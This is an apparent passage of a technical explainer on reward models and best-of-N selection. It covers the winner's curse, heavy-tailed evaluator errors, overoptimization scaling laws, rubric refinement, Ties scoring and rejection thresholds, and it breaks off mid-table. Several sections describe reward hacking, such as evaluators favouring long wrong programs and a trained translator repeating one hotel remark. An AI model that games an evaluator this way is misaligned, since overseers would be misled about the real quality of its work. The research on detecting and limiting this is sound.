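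Fourteen reward models, including a baseline that used only length, scored the answers on five benchmarks, for a total of 70 tests. The highest overall correlation was 0.473, but with 32 candidates, a correlation has to exceed 0.954 to guarantee anything.

In 30 of the 70 tests, the reward model did worse than a rule that always picks the answer in the same position, such as the seventeenth. This comparison is harsher than it sounds because Viola chose the best position for each benchmark after seeing the results. With about 500 questions and 32 positions, the best position should beat a random pick by roughly four percentage points through luck alone. A reward model could therefore lose to this rule and still be slightly better than chance, though a developer who scores 32 answers to every question expects much more than that.

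Some measures were better than others at identifying the reward models that chose well. Viola ranked the models by each measure and by their actual regret, then computed the rank correlation between the two orders. The median over the five benchmarks was 0.64 for the overall correlation, 0.82 for the average of the correlations computed separately for each question, and 0.86 for pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of answers to the same question that the model puts in the right order. Even a model with high pairwise accuracy can choose badly, because misplacing a single answer at the top of the ranking is enough to make it pick the wrong one.

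Frick and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used reward models for training. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on the preferences of each of nine reward models, then collected 12,190 votes from people who compared the resulting chatbots. A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs of responses was the best predictor of which chatbots people preferred. How well it ranked 20 existing language models by overall quality had almost no predictive value. The size of these differences is uncertain because the study used only nine reward models and one base model.

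A measure taken within prompts has its own weakness when a developer wants to choose one system for all prompts. Viola gives an example with two systems and two tasks.

| | True quality, task 1 | True quality, task 2 | True mean | Score, task 1 | Score, task 2 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| System B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

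The evaluator picks the better system on both tasks, so its recovery is 100 percent. But it overstates the difference between the systems on task 2 and understates it on task 1, so it gives the higher mean score to system B, which is worse overall.

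## More candidates, more pressure on the highest scores

A larger N gives best-of-N selection more good responses to choose from, but it also gives the evaluator more chances to greatly overrate a response. Suppose each candidate's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With 16 candidates, the highest score averages about 2.5. Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of that score, and the winner's quality is only about 1.25. The errors average zero over all candidates, but picking the highest score favours responses with positive errors, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

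Halving every score would calibrate this evaluator and remove the overstatement, but it would not change which responses are chosen. The curse alone does not make extra candidates harmful. With 1,000 candidates, the top score averages about 4.6 and the winner's quality about 2.3, so both the overstatement and the quality have grown. Adding candidates makes selection worse only if the responses at the very top of the ranking are worse than those a little below.

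### Average quality at each rank

Let u be a response's score rank among everything the language model might write for a prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at that rank. Q is a calibration curve with ranks in place of scores.

A candidate at rank u wins if the other N − 1 candidates all rank below it, which has probability uᴺ⁻¹. Any of the N candidates could be the winner, so the winner's rank has density N uᴺ⁻¹, and its average quality is

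V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N uᴺ⁻¹ du

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) base their analysis of best-of-N in *Whether or Where?* on this known identity. As N grows, the weight N uᴺ⁻¹ concentrates near u = 1, so the result depends on a smaller and smaller part of the curve.

Suppose Q rises in a straight line from 0.3 at the lowest rank to 0.7 at rank 0.99, but is only 0.2 for the top 1 percent of scores. The integral works out to

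V(N) = 0.2 + 0.99ᴺ (0.1 + 0.4 N / (N + 1))

| Candidates (N) | Picks from the top 1% of scores | Average quality of pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.60 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.61 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.46 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.24 |

Selecting the highest-scoring response works best with eight candidates, and with 64 it is worse than picking a response at random. But the fault lowers the average quality of all responses by only 0.005, so it would barely show in a test that averages over ordinary responses.

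An extra candidate changes the result only if it outranks the current leader. It moves the top rank from below a given value u to above it when the first N candidates all fall below u and the new one falls above, which has probability uᴺ(1 − u). This probability is largest at u = N / (N + 1), so the effect of adding the hundredth candidate depends mostly on the curve around rank 0.99.

Gui and colleagues prove that V(N) can't have more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, more candidates never reduce average quality. If Q rises and then falls, V either does the same or falls from the start. In that case, a developer can stop at the first N where another candidate doesn't help.

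A rising curve doesn't show that adding more candidates is safe. A fault confined to the top 0.1 percent of scores affects about 3 percent of picks with 32 candidates and 63 percent with 1,000. A curve that turns down at larger N could also fit any small-N data almost equally well.

### How the errors decide the outcome

Whether Q falls at the top depends on how likely very large errors are. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. The score is again quality plus error. A wrong answer gets the same score as a right one only if its error is one point larger, so the share of right answers at a given score depends on how much rarer the larger error is. The table shows this share for four kinds of error.

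| Distribution of errors | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 5 | Score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 75% | 68% | 60% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones | 69% | 60% | 12% | under 0.1% |

With normal (Gaussian) errors, the probability falls by a larger factor with each further point of error, so a higher score is always better evidence of a right answer. With Laplace errors, it falls by the same factor at every step, here about 2.7, so beyond a certain score the evidence stops improving. Student's t has heavy tails, so an error of 10 is not much rarer than an error of 9. A score of 10 is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right, and the share of right answers drifts back towards the 50 percent that a random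 pick would give.

In the last row, the errors are normally distributed but larger for wrong answers. Very high scores then come almost entirely from wrong answers, even though right answers score higher on average.

Gui and colleagues prove general versions of these results for quality that has a maximum and a minimum. If the errors are independent of quality, then as N grows, the expected quality of the response best-of-N selects approaches the highest possible quality with normal errors, a plateau with Laplace errors, and the average of all responses with heavy-tailed errors. If the errors are normal but their spread depends on quality, the selected response's quality approaches the level where the spread is largest. When that level is below average, best-of-N does worse than choosing at random.

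If even a tiny share of an evaluator's errors are heavy-tailed and the rest are normal, the top-scoring response eventually becomes no better on average than one picked at random as the number of candidates grows. With a smaller share, this takes more candidates. An evaluator that is sound except for a rare glitch on odd inputs can therefore look fine in every test with few candidates.

### Simulated scores

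Gui and colleagues first checked the theory on simulated scores. They combined three distributions of quality, nine kinds of error and six correlations between score and quality (from 0.5 to 0.95). For each of the 162 combinations, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 candidates.

The proofs apply most directly to the 54 combinations in which quality was spread evenly over a fixed range. In 24 of these, average quality rose and then clearly fell as the number of candidates grew. These were all the combinations that used the four heaviest-tailed error distributions, at all six correlations. The decline never occurred with normal or Laplace errors. Quality should also fall eventually when errors follow Student's t with 30 degrees of freedom, which has much lighter tails than those four, but it was still rising at 512 candidates.

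A better evaluator delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tails, increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best N from 12 to 32 and cut the later loss from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. Sampling 500 candidates would still have been unsafe here at a correlation of 0.95, which most developers would be very happy with.

In twelve further simulations, the spread of normally distributed errors depended on response quality. When the errors were largest for good responses, selection kept improving up to 512 candidates with all six evaluators. When they were largest for bad responses, selection got worse with four of the six, and in the worst case it did worse than choosing at random. One of those four evaluators ranked 82.8 percent of pairs correctly, so respectable ranking accuracy didn't rule out a decline.

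### Mathematics answers

For a test on real text, the researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and each of 1,319 easier school problems. Four reward models then scored the answers. When the reward models received both question and answer, as they normally would, none showed a statistically clear decline on either set.

The exception came when the researchers left out the question. The reward model Tulu-3 8B then picked correct answers most often with only four candidates, and its share of correct picks fell by 6.0 percentage points between 4 and 256 candidates (95 percent interval 3.2 to 8.8). Answers with scores in the top 1 percent were correct less often than average.

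The unusual input format, rather than the missing question, may have caused much of the decline. In the failing condition, the question was missing and the answer also appeared where the user's message normally goes. When the researchers kept the usual chat format and put "[Question omitted]" in place of the question, the decline shrank to 0.8 points, which could be chance. Pairing each answer with another problem's question made the ranking much less accurate but again produced no clear decline.

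### Real failures, all in code

The widest test used the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, which has 32 answers per question. Four language models wrote the answers. Viola had found that reward models often choose badly on this benchmark. Gui and colleagues examined 13 reward models on all five subjects, for 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared the four highest-scoring answers to every question with the average of all 32.

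In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top four answers were right at least as often as the average. The six exceptions were all in programming.

| Reward model | Program pairs ranked correctly | Best N | Correctness lost by N = 32, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 53.7% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.4% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Nemotron-340B | 47.7% | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46.4% | 1 | 4.5 |
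| InternLM2-7B | 45.2% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Starling-7B | 38.7% | 1 | 16.5 |

Only Eurus-7B showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. Four of the others did worse than a random pick as soon as there was a second candidate.

A developer who had measured ordinary pairwise accuracy would have seen these failures, because all six reward models ranked programs at close to chance or worse. The theory also allows failures that pairwise accuracy would miss. Across all 65 combinations, the check on the top four answers and pairwise accuracy predicted about equally well where a smaller N would help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the check scored 0.983 and pairwise accuracy 0.972, a difference that could be chance. The check has the advantage of indicating which values of N are at risk.

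Eurus-7B also failed with some writers and not others. The four programs it scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. In the other five failures, the difference from average was also positive for some writers and negative for others. The safe number of candidates therefore depends on the combination of evaluator, task and writer.

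The highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13 percent longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to run without syntax errors, include documentation and come with an explanation outside the code. This comparison doesn't establish which of these features raised the reward models' scores.

All of these reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and 32 candidates are too few to reveal a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores. The results show that failures were rare among older reward models at a modest N, but not how current ones behave with thousands of candidates.

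### Capping the number of candidates

A developer with some labelled answers can use the curve to limit N. Gui and colleagues split the questions in half. If the top four answers were worse than average on one half, they chose the N from 1 to 32 that worked best on that half and tested it on the other. Otherwise, they kept N at 32.

Compared with always using 32 candidates, the cap raised correctness by an average of 0.85 percentage points over all 65 combinations and by 9.24 points over the six failures. The failures account for essentially the whole gain (9.24 × 6/65 ≈ 0.85). For the four reward models whose best N was 1, the right cap means not using the reward model at all.

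Another remedy, soft selection, is to pick randomly among the candidates while giving higher-ranked ones a better chance. When the researchers tuned it on the same labels, it gained 0.68 points overall and 9.16 on the six failures, so the methods performed similarly. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection on models that control robots and described it as a modest mitigation. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of error.

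### Right and wrong answers compete for the top score

The methods above need labels. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) look for a warning sign in the scores alone. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one.

Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers are normally distributed, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. With two candidates, selecting the higher score helps if a right answer usually outscores a wrong one, which means μ_c > μ_w. With very many candidates, the group with the larger standard deviation produces the top score. If right answers have the higher mean and wrong answers the larger standard deviation, accuracy rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows.

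The highest of n normal scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting this equal for the two groups gives the number of candidates at which wrong answers catch up:

n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.4, n* is about 23. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.2, n* is about 270,000. A small error in the estimated standard deviations can therefore change the recommended N by orders of magnitude.

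Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score answers to mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. They summarise the scores for three combinations of dataset and language model, which gives 18 cases across the six reward models. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. For individual problems, both conditions held about 71 percent of the time.

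Average accuracy kept rising with more candidates, although accuracy on all of those problems would eventually fall if scores were normally distributed. With one reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, average accuracy rose from 32.6 percent with 32 candidates to 37.3 percent with 8,192. One explanation is that n* is often larger than the number of answers available. Another is that unusually low scores also increase the variance. On the school mathematics problems, wrong answers' scores had a longer tail at the low end for all six reward models, which widens the spread without producing more high scores, so the variance may overstate the danger.

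Average accuracy rose even though extra candidates hurt on some problems. On the subset where accuracy fell, the same reward model's accuracy dropped from 15.8 to 3.7 percent. The researchers chose that subset because accuracy fell on it, so a decline was expected, but its size shows how much a favourable average can hide. This is consistent with Gui and colleagues' finding that averages over mathematics problems did not clearly decline.

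To decide without labels when to stop sampling, Yano and colleagues fit two overlapping normal distributions to the scores collected so far for a problem. They treat the distribution with the higher mean as the scores of right answers and the other as the scores of wrong ones, and stop once they have at least 32 candidates and have passed the estimated n*. With a limit of 8,192 candidates, this method raised the Skywork model's accuracy on the declining subset from 3.7 to 7.9 percent and used 27.6 percent fewer samples. Overall accuracy stayed at 37.3 percent, so the main benefit is the reduction in samples.

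The method also assumes that right answers score higher on average, which was false for 11 percent of the problems. If every candidate is wrong, the fit can still find two groups, and the method would treat the higher-scoring group as right.

### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar responses

A different approach changes the scores before selection. An evaluator is less reliable on responses unlike those in its training data, and with more candidates, such responses have more chances to receive an undeserved high score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty that grows with how unfamiliar a response is:

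adjusted score = score − λ × unfamiliarity

One way to measure unfamiliarity is to train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features from ordinary responses by the same language model. The network predicts well on typical text, so a large error suggests that a response is unusual. Training requires prompts and generated responses but no labels.

The team trained the penalty on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 candidates for each test problem. The team compared selection by the reward model alone, by familiarity alone and by the adjusted score, on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks.

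| Benchmark | Selection by | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Familiarity | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Adjusted score | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Familiarity | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Adjusted score | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Familiarity | 22.9% | 22.1% |
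| BIG-Bench Hard | Adjusted score | 18.5% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline, and the adjusted score did better than either of its parts. On the other two benchmarks, familiarity alone worked best, so the reward model made the choice worse. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the reward model brought accuracy almost to zero. A penalty limits that damage but can't add the information about correctness that the reward model lacks.

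Some of the gain may come from formatting, since the prompt asked for the final answer in a particular format. In one example, the reward model gave its highest score among 1,000 responses to a long, wrong solution that ignored the format. With the penalty, the highest-scoring response was a short, correct one that followed it. A rule that rejected badly formatted answers might have captured part of the improvement, but the study doesn't report such a comparison. The penalty also has a drawback where originality matters, because it lowers the scores of unusual responses whether they are brilliant or bad.

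### From selection to training

Researchers had measured these declines long before the methods above. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one reward model, called the gold reward model, as a stand-in for human judgement and optimised against a different one. It tested both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to produce responses that score highly. To compare the two methods, it used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each moved the distribution of responses from the original model's.

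In both cases, the gold score followed a simple curve, but the formula depended on the method. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the curve for best-of-N is d(α − βd), where α and β are constants. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) restates the formula for reinforcement learning as

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

again with constants, which depend on the reward model's size and training data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and where log d = α/β − 1 for reinforcement learning, and then falls. The 2024 study found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

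The 2022 study found that reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence than best-of-N both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Developers often penalise KL divergence during training to limit the decline, but in that study's experiments the penalty didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence.

Best-of-N can't move far from the original model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the known limit on its KL divergence as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 4.5 for 256. Best-of-N also returns only responses that the original model wrote. If the model produces a text that fools the evaluator once in 1,000 attempts, that text appears in 1.6 percent of sets of 16. Training isn't restricted in this way and can make a rare text common. For example, a translation model trained on BLEURT learned to produce the same hotel remark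 for hundreds of unrelated sentences.

### Why errors at the top matter most in training

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out in *Chasing the Tail* which evaluator errors do the most harm in training. They assume that training finds the best compromise between a high score r and a small KL divergence. Training then multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty.

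Their theorem makes three further assumptions. True quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the original model's responses to each prompt. The evaluator's score depends only on true quality, so two equally good responses always get the same score. And the scores are also spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the evaluator can put responses in the wrong order but can't bunch its scores. If q(u) is the true quality of responses that score u, the average quality after training is

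∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/λ) du / [λ(e^(1/λ) − 1)]

while the KL divergence is the same however wrong the order is.

This has the same form as the best-of-N identity, except that an exponential replaces the weight N uᴺ⁻¹. At λ = 0.1, the top tenth of scores receives 63 percent of the weight and the bottom tenth less than 0.01 percent. A correct evaluator raises average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. Average quality still reaches 0.90 if the evaluator reverses the order of the worse half of responses, but only 0.60 if it reverses the better half instead. All three cases have a KL divergence of about 1.3, roughly that of best-of-N with nine candidates.

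Zhang and colleagues conclude that a reward model mainly has to rank the best responses correctly. But the weight in the formula depends on a response's score, not its true quality. In their examples of errors among poor responses, those responses only trade places with each other, so none of them scores highly. A poor response with a top score would do at least as much harm as misranking two excellent ones. The theorem therefore supports checking every response that scores near the top, whatever its quality. It assumes there are no random errors or ties, so it doesn't cover some of the most common faults of real evaluators.

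### Sharper rubrics for good responses

Zhang and colleagues used rubrics to improve the ranking of good responses. A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria written for a single prompt. Each criterion has a weight, and a response's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. Two good responses often meet the same criteria and so get the same score.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 write a rubric for each prompt, then gave it two strong responses and asked it to add or revise criteria to tell them apart. In the fullest version, they repeated this four times, each time using the two responses that scored highest under the current rubric, out of 16 from several strong models. For a medical prompt where two responses tied, GPT-4.1 added a criterion that the answer mention the need for urgent imaging, which only one of them did.

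They then trained Qwen3-8B-Base on general prompts with each version of the rubrics. GPT-4.1 compared the trained models' responses with those from Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Rubrics used in training | Wins against Qwen3-8B | Accuracy on pairs of better responses | Accuracy on pairs of weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good responses | 33.5% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
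| Refined with one pair of excellent responses | 36.8% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent responses | 38.7% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent, varied responses | 39.7% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The accuracies count ties as errors, so the initial rubrics' 40.3 percent on the better responses doesn't mean they did worse than chance. Refinement helped most on the better responses, in line with the theory. The results don't fit the theory exactly, since the rubrics with the highest accuracy on those responses did not produce the highest win rate.

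In longer training runs on medical and financial prompts, models trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Models trained on the most fully refined rubrics declined much later.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses. The researchers used one model for both to keep a mismatch between two judges from confounding the comparison, but the win rates therefore measure how well training matched the responses to GPT-4.1's preferences. HealthBench is a more independent check because it uses criteria curated by experts. The score there rose from 0.300 with the initial rubrics to 0.351 with the fullest refinement, so at least some of the improvement carried over.

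### When a perfect ranking is a poor training signal

An evaluator that ranks every response correctly is ideal for best-of-N, because it always picks the best candidate. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such an evaluator can still be bad for reinforcement learning, which also depends on how far apart the scores are.

Suppose a language model is equally likely to write any of three responses, and an evaluator scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in the correct order. In the simplest kind of model, with one adjustable parameter per response, the training step raises the best response's parameter in proportion to

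probability of the response × (its score − the average score)

This is 1/3 × 0.01, or about 0.003. With scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, it would be about 0.12, which is 37 times as much, even though the ranking is the same.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the inverse cube root of the scores' variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The variance covers the responses that the language model is likely to write to one prompt, so an evaluator with a wide range of scores can still give a weak signal if most of that range falls on responses the model almost never produces.

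They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate evaluator can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, provided the inaccurate one gives a much higher score to some good response. This second proof assumes the simplified kind of model above and exact gradients, whereas real training has to estimate them.

In their main experiment, they trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, using another reward model's scores in place of human judgement. Five of the evaluators they compared were ordinary reward models, which ranked between 58.7 and 66.0 percent of the language model's response pairs correctly. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between the scores used in place of human judgement while keeping their order, so it ranked every pair correctly. On a common scale, its scores had a variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for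 the ordinary reward models.

The perfectly accurate evaluator raised true quality significantly more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one ordinary reward model worked better than training on the true scores, which had a variance of 0.256. That advantage may not last, because with longer training on an imperfect reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could decline.

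High variance does not make up for low accuracy, either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the largest variance produced the largest rise in its own score for every language model, but it was inaccurate, and true quality did not rise to match. The best reward model also depended on which language model was being trained.

Transforming the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which response best-of-N picks, but it can change how fast a model trained on them learns. An evaluator that gives good responses 9.1 and excellent ones 9.2 may work well for choosing among candidates but provide too weak a signal for training.

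## Several good answers, or none

A ranking always puts one candidate first, even if several are equally good or none is fit to use. When several are equally good, the evaluator should give them nearly equal scores, all above the score of any bad candidate. When none is fit to use, it should give them all scores low enough to show that. Pairwise accuracy and recovery don't measure whether an evaluator does either of these things.

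### Questions with several right answers

Ties, one of the six parts of RewardBench 2, covers questions with several right answers. Malik and colleagues wrote its 102 prompts by hand with some help from AI models. One example is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The Ties score combines two conditions:

- Ordering: every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.
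- Margin: the gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers.

Suppose a reward model scores three right answers 2.1, 2.0 and 0.4, and a wrong answer 0.3. The ordering condition holds, but the margin condition fails because the right answers differ by up to 1.7 and the lowest-scoring one beats the wrong answer by only 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that 85 percent of people prefer the first right answer to the third, while only 52 percent prefer the third to the wrong answer.

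Adding a constant to all four scores or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change either result, so the test works for reward models with any scale. But the margin condition depends on the spacing of the scores. If the two highest scores were 0.42 and 0.41, the order would be the same and the reward model would pass.

An evaluator can be good at finding the one right answer among four, as most of RewardBench 2 requires, and still do poorly on Ties. These results are from 2025:

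| Evaluator | Overall score | Ties score |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 81.2 |
| LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 80.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 76.1 | 88.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 67.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75.4 | 67.2 |

The overall score is the average of the six parts, including Ties. On the other five parts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averages 77.0 and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 averages 73.6, so including Ties reverses their order. Ties has only 102 prompts, so a score of about 80 has a standard error of roughly 4 points. Small differences could be due to chance, but a gap of 21 points is too large for that.

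Training data can matter a great deal. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct on two collections of preferences. The best models trained on just one collection or the other scored 62.4 and 56.0 on Ties, while the best model trained on both scored 87.6. Combining the collections helped a Llama model of similar size much less, raising its score from about 70 to 76.4.

More training on preferences can also lower the Ties score. In *BiArbiter*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small evaluator for several tasks at once, including ranking responses and checking the work of coding agents. Its Ties score fell from 87.2 to 78.8, while its scores for safety, mathematics and staying on topic rose by 2.7 to 5.6 points, and its overall score hardly changed. The researchers attribute the drop to a part of the training that pushes scores apart. They suggest penalising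 score differences between equivalent responses, but leave this to future work.

Very small reward models can do far worse on Ties than overall. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 44.5 overall and 4.9 on Ties. Part of this gap comes from differences in scoring. Random scores would pick the one right answer out of four 25 percent of the time, but they would put three right answers above three wrong ones only once in 20 attempts, and seven right answers above seven wrong ones only once in 3,432.

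Other results from 2026 are hard to compare with these. *VERA* (2026) has judges pick a single answer to each Ties prompt, and warns that its figures can't be compared with the published ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the 102 Ties prompts because they don't fit its test of picking the best response.

### What arbitrary preferences cost

If "red" and "green" are equally good answers, a reward model that always scores "red" higher does not make a single selection worse. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 candidates on seven sets of tasks. The overall benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the choices, but the Ties score predicted that quality less well. Their explanation is that none of these tasks directly tests the skill that Ties measures.

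Repeated selection reduces variety. Suppose a language model names each of seven colours equally often. If the reward model always scores "red" slightly higher, best-of-16 returns "red" whenever at least one candidate is "red", which happens 92 percent of the time (1 − (6/7)¹⁶).

Training on the scores can make this narrowing permanent. Suppose the four answers, again scored 2.1, 2.0, 0.4 and 0.3, start out equally likely. Under the formula Zhang and colleagues used, each answer's probability after training is proportional to exp(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the KL penalty. With λ = 0.1, the trained model gives the first right answer 73 percent of the time, the second 27 percent, and the third about once in 33 million attempts. If all three right answers had scored 2.0, the model would give each a third of the time. Either model would almost always be right, so a correctness test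 would not detect the lost variety.

Malik and colleagues give this risk as a reason for the margin condition, but they didn't measure variety in trained models. Passing the condition doesn't guarantee variety. Right answers scoring 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 pass easily against a wrong one scoring 0.3, but with λ = 0.1 they would end up with shares of 67, 24 and 9 percent. Variety after training depends on how large the score differences between good answers are compared with λ.

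### When every candidate is poor

Best-of-N returns its highest-scoring candidate even when all the candidates are bad. Peng and colleagues used their evaluator to choose among eight recorded attempts by a coding agent at each of 200 software problems. The chosen attempt solved 15 percent of the problems, compared with 9.5 percent for a random attempt. The other 85 percent of chosen attempts failed their tests, probably because in most cases none of the eight worked.

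A developer may want to set an acceptability threshold, a quality level below which the system returns nothing or passes the question to a person. Scores trained on pairwise comparisons don't provide one, because adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the comparisons unchanged. A person who finds both responses excellent but prefers the first gives the same label as a person who finds both terrible but prefers the first.

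Annotators can supply the missing information if they are allowed to reject both responses. Rho and Lee (2025) point out in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* that an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, had a label for pairs in which neither response was valid. Its creators removed those pairs before training.

### Letting people reject everything

Rho and Lee keep the rejections and train on them. Their reward model borrows from economics, where models of consumer choice include an "outside option" of buying nothing. A labeller sees one or more responses to a prompt and either picks the best or rejects them all. Rejecting them all has a value C(x), which is the labeller's standard for prompt x. It may be high for a factual question and low for a request for a poem. Let R be a response's value minus C(x). If each option's value also has independent random noise of a standard form (the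 Gumbel distribution), then

P(response i chosen) = exp Rᵢ / (1 + Σ exp Rⱼ)

P(all rejected) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp Rⱼ)

where the sums run over all the responses shown. The 1 stands for the outside option, whose score is always 0. Adding a constant to every response's score no longer cancels, because it changes how often people should reject everything.

| Scores of two responses | First chosen | Second chosen | Both rejected | First preferred to second |
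|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 73% |
| −2 and −3 | 11% | 4% | 84% | 73% |

An ordinary comparison gives the same result in both rows, but the rejection rates differ clearly. Half of people would accept a response with a score of 0 if they saw it alone, so a positive score means that acceptance is more likely than rejection.

The zero point is correct only if the training data contain rejections at their natural rate. Suppose people reject both responses 60 percent of the time and choose each response 20 percent of the time. A developer who resamples the data until all three outcomes are equally common will raise every score by log 3, or about 1.1. A response whose correct score is −1 would then score 0.1 and look acceptable.

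Even a correct zero point is the best cut-off only when both kinds of mistake cost the same. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the standard rule for acting on a calibrated probability. Applied here, a system should show a response if its probability of being acceptable is at least

cost of showing a bad response / (cost of showing a bad response + cost of withholding a good one)

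If showing a bad response is nine times as harmful as withholding a good one, a response should be shown only when the probability that it is good is at least 90 percent, which corresponds to a score of log 9, or 2.2. Gans argues for accounting for the harm of each error after training, since building it into the training can discard information needed by a later user who weighs the errors differently. The argument is weaker when people find it hard to apply the right cut-off themselves.

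### Stopping once a response passes

With a zero point, a system can also stop sampling early. Rho and Lee divide a budget of, say, 32 candidates into batches of 16. After each batch, the system returns the highest-scoring response so far if its score passes a threshold. If no response has passed when the budget runs out, the system can return nothing.

A threshold of 0 saves the most time but becomes riskier as the number of candidates grows. Suppose every response to a hard prompt is bad and the reward model wrongly gives 2 percent of them a positive score. The chance that at least one passes is 2 percent with one candidate, 28 percent with 16 and 48 percent with 32.

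Rho and Lee therefore also test a threshold that rises with the number of candidates. They collect scores for prompts on which the language model rarely writes anything acceptable. If F(s) is the share of these scores at or below s, the threshold τ for N candidates satisfies

F(τ)ᴺ = F(0)

If 5 percent of single responses to hard prompts have positive scores, F(0) is 0.95. To keep the chance that any of 16 candidates passes at 5 percent, the threshold must exceed 99.68 percent of the scores. Checking after 16 candidates and again after 32 raises the overall chance of a pass to 7.4 percent, because there are two opportunities to pass.

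In the experiment, a small language model was given the openings of film reviews and had to continue them positively. A sentiment classifier replaced human judgement, scoring responses from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counted as acceptable. To simulate labellers, the researchers added random noise to the scores of two responses and to the outside option's score of 0, then recorded the option with the highest result as the labeller's choice. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

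| Method, up to 32 candidates | Acceptable responses approved | Bad responses approved | Acceptable responses withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
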